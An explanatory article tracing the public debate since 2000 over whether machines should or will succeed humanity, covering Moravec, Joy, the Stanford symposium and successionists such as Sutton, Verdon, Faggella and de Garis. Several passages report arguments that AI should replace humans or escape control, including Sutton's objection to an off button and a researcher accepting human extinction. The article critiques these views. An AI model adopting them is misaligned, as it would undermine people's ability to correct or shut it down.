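# Will humans or machines inherit the earth? The public debate and public opinion since 2000

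## How the question reached the public, 1988 to 2001

If engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or surpasses human intelligence, machines might replace humans in shaping the future. Science fiction had dealt with the idea for decades. It became a subject of serious public argument around 2000, after two computer scientists published books predicting when such machines would arrive and a third, Bill Joy, called for a halt to some of the research. Inventors, writers, campaigners and politicians have argued about it ever since.

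The phrase "inherit the earth" combines three questions: whether machines will surpass people, whether they would then displace people, and whether they should. Machines might reach human-level AI, which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, or go on to superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. An answer to one question does not settle the others. A person can expect superintelligence within decades and still expect people to stay in charge of it, or can think displacement a real prospect and want to prevent it, as Joy did.

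People also mean different things by losing the earth. Extinction means that no humans are left. Displacement means that machines take over the work, wealth and resources on which people depend, so that any remaining humans live at the margins. Merger means that human minds join with machines, through implants, gradual replacement of brain parts or copying of minds. Handover is a lasting transfer of control over society to AI while humans live on, perhaps in comfort. Succession, a wider term, covers every case in which machines replace humans as the beings that shape the future, whether or not humans die out. An engineered plague that killed everyone would cause extinction without succession, because no machines would take humans' place. People disagree about whether merged beings would still be human, and therefore about whether merger counts as succession.

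### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did more than most to supply the dates used in the debate. He first set out his full forecast in a 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and revised it several times. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other major circuit in the human nervous system. The retina detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do, so he could estimate that doing its job would take a billion calculations a second, about the power of an average supercomputer at the time. Scaling up, he calculated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand such supercomputers, or a million personal computers.

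For most of the century, he wrote, machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years. A million is a thousand times a thousand, so a single personal computer would need two such periods to catch up with a million of its 1995 ancestors:

20 years × log(1,000,000) / log(1,000) = 40 years

That points to about 2035. Moravec himself wrote "less than fifty years", which left some margin.

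Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second (100 × 1 million × 10). The estimate depends mostly on the next step, which multiplies this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina, giving 100 trillion. As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov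 could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because he gave no independent reason for that fraction.

The new total was ten times the one in *Mind Children*. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The date hardly moved, since the price of computing had begun to fall faster. Even at the old rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the date by less than seven years. The forecast is therefore fairly safe against mistakes about the retina, but much more exposed to a slowdown in hardware and to the possibility that the main thing missing was something other than hardware.

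Moravec's adviser, the AI researcher John McCarthy, had taken that view, holding that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's calculation leaves out software, and he admitted in 1995 that AI research had so far dealt with only about a millionth of the problem. He expected robotics to supply the rest from the bottom up, in four generations of about ten years each: robots with the brainpower of a reptile from 2000, of a mammal from 2010, of a primate from 2020 and of a human from 2030. His figure of 100 trillion instructions a second also assumes that efficient programs can imitate clusters of neurons throughout the brain as well as they imitate the retina. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

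Moravec's account of how machines would displace humans is separate from this arithmetic and appears in the 1995 essay. In it, robots take over production and put people out of work. Voters respond by taxing the robot companies and paying everyone a pension, with a retirement age that gradually falls towards birth. Humans keep the vote, and the law requires companies to build obedience into their machines. Anyone who wants to become a machine must renounce legal standing as a human and leave Earth. In space, former humans and former companies redesign themselves and compete without limit. Some time after 2100 their expansion overtakes Earth, where people may survive only as simulations. Each stage rests on guesses about politics and economics that are far less rigorous than the retina calculation. Moravec also had separate moral reasons for accepting such heirs.

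### Two books and an essay

In 1999 Moravec published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Both men predicted from the growth of computing power that machines would surpass people within the coming century. The leading American newspapers and magazines noticed the books and often reviewed them very favourably, according to a symposium announcement that Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list. Moravec expected robots to succeed people, while Kurzweil expected people to join with their machines and live almost for ever.

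Joy replied to both in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to take him for an enemy of technology. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book to read.

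The passage in it that troubled Joy most was one Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy learned who had written it only when he reached the next page. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain control without a revolt and without people ever deciding to hand it over. People might let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complex for humans to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

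Joy found a harsher mechanism in Moravec's *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, even without malice. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec added that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Joy did not think people could escape by merging with machines, because he doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human.

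Joy based his claim that such machines were coming on the same trends in computer hardware as the two books. Until the year before, he had thought that progress in chips might stop around 2010. News of electronics built from single molecules changed his mind, and he now expected computers a million times as powerful by 2030. He acknowledged that his own experience suggested otherwise, since in all his years of designing software he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. That experience had also given him a low opinion of engineers' ability to foresee what their systems would do.

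Much of the essay is about a different danger, that humans might destroy themselves, in most cases without leaving a successor. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of machines from individual molecules) and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but knowledge alone might allow a small group to kill on a vast scale with these technologies. Joy covered both dangers under one title, but evidence that someone could engineer a plague is not evidence that robots will outcompete people.

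His remedy was relinquishment, which meant ceasing to develop technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected emigration into space because it would abandon most people, and their problems might follow those who left. He also rejected defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. He cited as precedents the United States' unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons.

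Joy knew that verification would be hard. He wanted an inspection system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets so that companies would accept inspection. Scientists would swear to a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance over privacy. He also acknowledged a problem with the precedent. Governments had mostly run the old weapons programmes, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and no clear line separated their military from their civilian uses. A state that renounced robotics would therefore give up an industry, not just a weapon.

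### The Stanford symposium

Joy defended the proposal in public almost at once, at a free symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised the event. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the crowd at 700 to 800. Some watched by video from a second room because the lecture hall could not hold everyone.

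The speakers argued first about how soon intelligent machines would arrive. According to notes by another attendee, Craig Kaplan, in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would have at least the power of all human brains together. Moravec described household robots with the intelligence of a guppy and expected machines to surpass people within the next century. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of artificial selection), was unconvinced. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a Slashdot contributor signing as csy reported Holland's view that software had not kept pace with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips. Holland believed that machine intelligence would come, but not by 2100, and he said that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed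 unless a strong theory supported them. Moravec and Kurzweil were relying on a trend rather than a theory.

John Koza, who invented genetic programming, estimated that the brain performs about 10 to the 15th operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, and called that many operations a "brain-second". His experiments had begun to produce results comparable to human performance after one to three brain-seconds of computing, but evolving the equivalent of a whole mind would take vastly more.

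Joy was largely alone in favouring relinquishment. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, gave three reasons against it: people who stop doing research no longer know what they are talking about, bad actors will get the technology anyway, and the technology can save lives. He wanted to find out first whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. When Joy asked him the same question about biological weapons, Merkle said he was not sure. A reader who commented on csy's summary remembered a show of hands in which about half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attack and about a third thought it favoured defence, but over two thirds raised their hands when Merkle asked who wanted more study. Moravec thought relinquishment unworkable because the technologies were so easy to develop. Kurzweil mocked Joy with a spoof press release, then conceded near the end that completely unrestrained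 development was probably naive.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, answered the title question most directly, with a no. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on The Technium, he argued that replacement is rare in nature. Most new species find new niches among the old ones, and most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change or comets. He expected people to redefine themselves instead of disappearing, and he wanted them to raise robots as they raise children, with values that would make them good citizens once they were beyond control. Moravec also reasoned from biology but drew the opposite lesson from the Panama isthmus. Their examples can both be right, because newcomers drive out the old inhabitants when the two need the same things. The disagreement is therefore about whether robots would compete with people for land, energy and materials.

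Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who led the SETI Institute's search for extraterrestrial intelligence, talked mainly about telescopes. Hofstadter distinguished between the dangers that Joy had conflated: a "High IQ" route to destruction, in which intelligent machines take over the earth, and a "Low IQ" route, in which tiny replicating machines consume it.

No one on the panel doubted that intelligent machines were eventually possible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly his doing. He had not wanted another debate about whether a machine could be conscious, and the panel, as csy reported, "did not include any serious naysayers". No one on stage argued for Searle's objection, which had been half of the conversation in the hotel bar, so the panel's agreement is poor evidence that machines will surpass people.

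### From Stanford to television

In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon held a one-day conference with several of the same speakers, and Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) described this panel too as "mostly true believers". The reporter recalled that one panelist, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Raj Reddy, founder of the university's Robotics Institute, dissented. He said that none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not think society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities.

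Michael Dertouzos rejected relinquishment in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), arguing that it was arrogant to suppose human reasoning could foresee where research would lead. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Joy and Kurzweil took the argument to television in the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001), a debate recorded on 7 December 2001. The programme presented viewers with a choice between embracing such a future and trying to stop it, which made the two guests look further apart than they were. Earlier that year, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) had remarked that people often paired him with Joy as the optimist against the pessimist, although he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies. He wanted oversight, which was not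 one of the programme's two options.

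## The case that machines should succeed humanity

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about what to do, but neither wanted machines to take humanity's place. Successionists hold that succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. Few of them set out the whole case. Put together from its different advocates, it runs as follows:

1. Minds do not depend on biology. Whatever nerve cells do in a brain, other materials could do as well.
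2. Value lies in intelligence or in experience, whatever the species of the being that has them.
3. Machines could have far more of both than humans do, and could carry them much further through space and time.
4. Machines would be humanity's children, and good parents give way to their children.
5. Resisting succession is therefore parochial, a mere preference for one's own kind.

### Machines as children

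Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued mainly that minds do not depend on biology. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, began with ageing. Surgeons already replaced failing organs, and he expected them to go on to replace nearly every part of the body. The brain would be harder, because a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were, so engineers would have to replace it part by part. He argued that they would not need to copy every detail, because each system in a living body has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on. A new part would only have to reproduce the old one's important effects on its neighbours.

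Minsky thought engineers could one day fit a lifetime of human memory into something the size of a pea. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed many experiments on memory and found that people retained no more than about two bits of information a second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky thought engineers could also build minds that ran a million times faster than human ones, to which half a minute might seem as long as a year. Some philosophers said that machines would always lack a vital ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. He thought they assumed what they set out to prove.

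Minsky saw little sense in dividing people and machines into "us" and "them". He borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" and answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." This blurs the important difference between a machine that a person has become and one that engineers build from scratch. Someone who replaces their brain with artificial parts, one at a time, can claim to have become the machine and lost nothing, but a machine built from scratch continues nobody's life. Most of Minsky's essay is about replacing brains, so it gives little reason to welcome machines built from scratch.

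Moravec based his argument for succession on a comparison between robots and children. In *Mind Children* he pointed out that people already pass on much of what they are through teaching, books and tools rather than genes. Robots that learned human culture would continue that part of the inheritance. He likened humanity to ageing parents who benefit for a while from their children's work and then fade away. In *Robot* he advised people to give the machines every advantage and to bow out when they could no longer contribute. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) also drew a loose parallel with evolution, likening the flexibility of industrial machinery without computers to that of single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates.

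Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta took up the comparison in the 2020s. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward, and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2023 he gave a talk titled "AI Succession". According to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 340* (2023), its thesis was that humans will create machines that surpass them and then succeed them as the main force behind progress. Sutton thought that with careful management humanity could have a "comfortable retirement", and he did not predict that machines would kill anyone. At a conference in Toronto the same year, according to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that people should treat some AI systems more as citizens than as tools, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves. He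 made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

Sutton has also used the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned a child off when it did the wrong thing. They would not, but they do spend years shaping the child's values, and the law restrains it afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point to Sutton, saying that parents should not decide that a son will be president but are right to try to raise children who are honest and refuse to do harm, and that developers could aim for the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton did not dispute this, and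 added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

That condition is hard to meet, because most of the people who would lose control of the future have never agreed to have such children. The comparison also fails because human children take over as their parents grow old and die, whereas machines could take over from people in the prime of life and from their sons and daughters.

### Value without species

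Even if machines are humanity's children, so are future humans. To show that machines should inherit ahead of them, successionists need to establish that a being's species has no bearing on its value. When the *Wall Street Journal* writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Google co-founder Larry Page had made a similar point in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of speciesism.

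Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, built a movement on this claim. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 to push for the fastest possible development of AI, and he wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Sigal Samuel, who quoted him in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), also listed his prominent sympathisers. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's chip company. Both men evidently like the movement's enthusiasm for fast development, but that doesn't mean they want machines to replace people, and investing in a chip company is weak evidence of anyone's view on that.

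Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, based his case on how capable machines could become. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of times more capable than humans, and expected humanity to split over whether to build them. Cosmists would see building them as a duty and the next step in evolution, which mattered far more than the fate of one species on one planet. Terrans would want to forbid it, because nobody could be sure that artilects would tolerate humans. De Garis thought the two sides would go to war late in this century and kill billions of people. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too capable to stop, and the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. He admitted to being torn but sided with the Cosmists.

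De Garis's forecast of war assumes that both camps will be large and that neither will accept a compromise, such as strict limits or artilects that leave for space. He had little evidence for either assumption. But he was more candid than most successionists about the danger to humans. He wanted artilects even though he thought they might exterminate people, and he did not promise that humanity would live on in retirement.

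The phrase "intelligence or experience" in the argument covers two different things, since a machine could perhaps solve any problem and feel nothing at all. A galaxy full of such machines would be a triumph if intelligence is what counts, but worth no more than a galaxy of rocks if experience is. Verdon and de Garis write mostly about intelligence. Anyone who bases the argument on experience also has to show that machines can have it, which remains an open question.

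Even if machines would be more valuable than humans, it does not follow that they should take humanity's place, because the two might coexist. Successionists need an additional premise, either that humans and machines cannot share the available resources or that people ought to bring about the greatest possible total of value, regardless of who loses. The second premise is open to the objection that, whatever quantity one picks, the arrangement of matter that maximises it may contain nothing anyone would recognise as good. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of successionism, agreed with that objection but pointed out that successionism need not maximise anything, since someone might simply want to replace every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus. The commenter called that preference crazy, because the copies could not keep themselves going, but could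 imagine people one day feeling that way about a much later and more compassionate model. This version avoids the objection but also gives up the reason for replacing anyone, since a person who admires the model could just as well want it to exist alongside humans.

### The worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, welcomes machine heirs only if they are good enough to be what he calls worthy successors. In a 2025 news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he defined the "moral aim" of advanced AI as creating an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself".

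In his essays Faggella gives two main criteria for a successor. It must be conscious, so that a future under its control contains experience. It must also be autopoietic. Biologists use this term for systems that produce and maintain themselves, but Faggella uses it more broadly, for a being that keeps expanding its powers and discovering new kinds of value, which rules out a machine that repeats the same blissful moment forever. A machine could meet both criteria and still treat humans badly. Faggella does not think every succession would be welcome. When Wright (2026), the journalist and author of *Nonzero*, interviewed him in January 2026, they discussed whether AI sentience matters and which succession scenarios to avoid.

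The hard part is checking, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines and people would have to judge a mind that, by definition, had gone far beyond theirs. Since the machine might fail the test, they would also have to remain able to stop it until they had decided, and Sutton's objection to the off button would apply throughout that period.

Faggella has promoted the idea at a series of gatherings. He held one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and told a reporter beforehand that it was about "posthuman transition", not AI that serves forever as humanity's tool. Samuel attended the next, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She found people there from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help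 shape the US government's AI policy.

Faggella told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask cosmic questions instead. He described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't humans let it? The room applauded loudly. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave, telling him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

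Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should ask AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then let it direct its own evolution, and said that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company thought humans need not survive at all, because AI developers had trained their models on human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it."

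Samuel concluded that successionism was no longer a fringe view and was becoming highly influential. The guest list is weak evidence for this, since it included Carson and Samuel, who both reject the idea. Her conversations are better evidence, because at least one researcher at a leading company cheerfully told her that he accepts human extinction. They don't show how many of his colleagues agree.

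### Any heir, a worthy heir or a last resort

Verdon comes closest to welcoming any successor, because he trusts the process that would produce it. He wants to speed up whatever form of machine intelligence evolution and competition favour. Faggella would reject many of the machines that such a race might produce. Sutton is harder to place, because he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that people should try to make the future good, but he also warned against "entitlement", the feeling that humans were here first and so should always have things their way.

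The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça would accept machine heirs only if something such as a pandemic or a ruined climate made human extinction unavoidable. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they argued that humans have intrinsic value and that people ought to prevent human extinction. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on an online forum, similarly argues that trying to create a worthy AI successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but that people should not choose one because it would be "better".

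In practice, this last-resort view has little in common with the others. It gives no reason to hurry, since if AI might cause extinction, building it sooner could bring about the very outcome it is meant to be a fallback for. The view also doesn't require anyone to step aside, because the machines would inherit a world that humans had already lost. A person can accept it and still oppose succession for as long as humans have a chance.

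Advocates also differ over who counts as an heir. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, complained that journalists apply the term only to people who would build separate machines and let them displace humans, as an invasive species displaces an island's native species. Many others in the industry want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. *Why I am not a successionist* draws a similar line between humans evolving from apes and an imagined case in which apes kept llamas for meat, and the llamas grew clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over the planet. Minsky's people with artificial brains resemble the apes' descendants. Sutton's and Faggella's machines are closer to the llamas, although humans would have designed the machines and taught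 them human culture, which the comparison leaves out.

### From what will happen to what should happen

Several advocates add to the steps above the premise that evolution is heading toward machine minds anyway. Sutton gave Patel a version in four parts. He argued first that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that people disagree about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that control will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four parts.

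He could have questioned two of them. The world had no single government when states agreed to the bans on biological and chemical weapons that Joy admired, so the lack of one does not prove that states could never limit AI. The claim that intelligence brings power is less certain than it sounds. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who debated with Sutton in Toronto, said that smarter beings have virtually never exterminated less smart ones. He overstated this, since many palaeontologists hold early human hunters partly responsible for the extinction of the mammoths, but among people the cleverest do not usually rule. Rifat also listed a point of agreement among the panel that is hard to reconcile with Sutton's argument, which was that technological progress often looks inevitable but individual decisions can matter.

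Even if all four parts are true, they show only that resistance would eventually fail, not that succession would be good. Doctors don't treat the certainty of death as a reason to hasten it. Sutton makes this jump openly in the lecture abstract *The future of AI*. He wrote that people can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that if so they should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". To reach that conclusion, he needs the premise that the universe develops in a good direction.

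Sutton attempted an argument for succession in his conversation with Patel. He divided the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to things that intelligent beings design. Plants and animals, including humans, make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand their creations and can change them at will. This may explain why the transition is important, but important changes can be terrible. Patel observed that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed. Sutton himself said that it felt to him like a choice whether people regard the machines as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to fear. If so, his account of the universe's history does not settle whether people should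 welcome the machines.

Verdon relies on evolution even more. E/acc's founding texts draw on a thermodynamic theory that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture more and more energy, and that intelligent civilisations do this best. Samuel quoted him as calling the movement a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. It does require faith, because nobody can derive from physics that using more energy is better. Similarly, the northern mammals in Moravec's example outcompeted the marsupials when the Americas joined, but that doesn't mean the marsupials deserved to die out.

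### Davis and the purpose of humanity

The writer Ginevra Lily Davis developed the evolutionary argument at greater length in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine. She started from two posts by Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded xAI. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, loads its main software and then falls idle. In 2025 Musk wrote that humans increasingly appeared to be one, and he did not repeat his hope that they were more than that.

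Davis thought the image was accurate and asked whether it might also be the meaning of life. Carbon, she argued, is suited to starting evolution without help, because its bonds are stable at room temperature but can be broken by lightning or ultraviolet light. Silicon is suited to digital computing, but no natural process could arrange its atoms into a working chip. Carbon minds therefore had to come first and build the silicon ones. Once digital minds exist, they have a great advantage because they can copy themselves, test changes on the copies and keep only the ones that work. Superintelligence would explain why humans exist and would matter on a cosmic scale. It would even have personal meaning, because developers train AI models on the writing of almost everyone who has posted on the internet.

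The weak point is her use of the word "purpose". She wrote that the purpose of a finch's curved beak is to crack nuts, although nobody designed it, and that humans might be for building superintelligence in the same sense. But finches have such beaks because ancestors with better beaks ate better and left more young. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence. Human intelligence spread because it helped people find food, cooperate and compete, and computers came much later as a by-product.

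Davis saw that having a purpose would not be enough. She cited a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food, a purpose few people would embrace. So the superintelligence also has to be good, and she offered a kind of wager in favor of building it. If some things really do matter, this must be part of the universe and not a quirk of carbon-based brains, and a greater mind should be able to discover it. If nothing matters, people lose nothing by building the machine.

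The wager leaves out two possibilities. A mind might discover what is good and not care, as many people do. Or things might matter because they matter to particular beings, in which case humans could lose everything they value without any loss to the universe. Samuel holds this second view and offers it as a reply to successionists. Davis acknowledged that the machines' preferences might be deeply incompatible with those of humans, and called creating such machines an act of trust. She also noted that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way in 1996, when he was 17 and believed that a superintelligence would be more likely than any human to find out what is right. He gave up the idea some years later and became the best-known person warning that such a machine would destroy everything people care about.

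### Musk's post of October 2026

Musk used the image again in October 2026, suggesting that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post as a recasting of his old warning. The post could mean that he had come round to successionism, and Davis had already asked whether the 2025 post meant that he had given up. It could also mean that he was making the best of something he could not prevent, and the IBTimes UK report noted that he remained concerned about AI safety.

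Two interviews that autumn, both available in Chinese translation, support the second reading. On 20 October Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to control machines far more intelligent than themselves. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), he expected superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He proposed building curiosity and a love of truth into AI so that it would find human civilisation worth preserving. On 1 December *Tablet* magazine released the second interview, which Huxiu published under the same Chinese title, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Musk repeated that humanity might be only a boot program, but said that he was still on the human team and that ideally superintelligence would watch over people.

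Musk therefore predicts succession, in the sense that machines will shape the future, and wants humans to survive it. Neither position requires him to believe that machines deserve the future more than people do. That belief separates Faggella and de Garis from people who only expect machines to prevail. Musk may also have meant the post more warmly than the interviews suggest. He has used the same image for twelve years and has shown at least three different attitudes toward it.

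### Why the view attracts people

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay posted online, offers an explanation of the view's appeal that does not depend on its merits. People who build AI may believe that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think well of themselves and their work. This conflict is uncomfortable, and it grows as human-level AI gets closer and more of their friends work on it. Ideas that relieve the discomfort spread, especially the ideas that AI workers are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Most people in the field settle for milder reassurance, such as the thought that it is better for the good guys to build it first or that the risk is not so high. Successionism is rarer but relieves the discomfort more fully, because someone who thinks it good for machines to replace humanity no longer has to dread that outcome.

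This explanation is plausible for the researcher on the hotel balcony, but it explains less well where the idea came from. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 and Minsky published his essay in 1994, when hardly anyone in the field felt that human-level AI was close. The essay proposing this explanation says that cultural evolution draws on existing ideas, which could include Moravec's and Minsky's. If successionism were more common near the AI companies, that would not confirm the explanation, since people who already liked the idea of machine heirs may have gone into AI for that reason.

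The origin of a belief also doesn't refute it. A comforting belief can be true, and the opposite view can be explained in the same way. Evolution favoured creatures that protected their own kind, so people would probably feel loyal to humanity whether or not they had good reason to. The memetic account can, however, weaken an appeal to authority. If AI researchers would find successionism attractive regardless of its merits, then the support of some eminent researchers is poor evidence that it is right.

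## The case that the future should stay human

In 2015 Elon Musk and Larry Page quarrelled over whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice. Since then philosophers, a pope, AI researchers and tens of thousands of petitioners have opposed handing the future to machines, often for incompatible reasons. Some argue that people may favour their own kind, and others that human dignity comes from God. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would welcome non-human minds one day, and object only to the kind companies are likely to build now.

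### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The quarrel between Musk and Page began at Musk's 44th birthday party, at a resort in Napa Valley, California. The account in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom were at the party. Page, then chief executive of Google, said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human, according to a report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). They stopped speaking soon afterwards, and Musk helped to found OpenAI later that year.

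Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at his 2013 party instead, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. In April 2026, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, he testified that it existed because Page had called him a specieist, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also told the jury that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. That last detail rests on Musk's word, and it helped his case to show that OpenAI began as a defence of humanity. There is better evidence for Page's general view. In a passage of *Life 3.0* quoted by Slashdot, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing that digital life was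 "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

The charge of speciesism comes from arguments about animals. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, so if a pig and a child feel the same pain, it counts equally.

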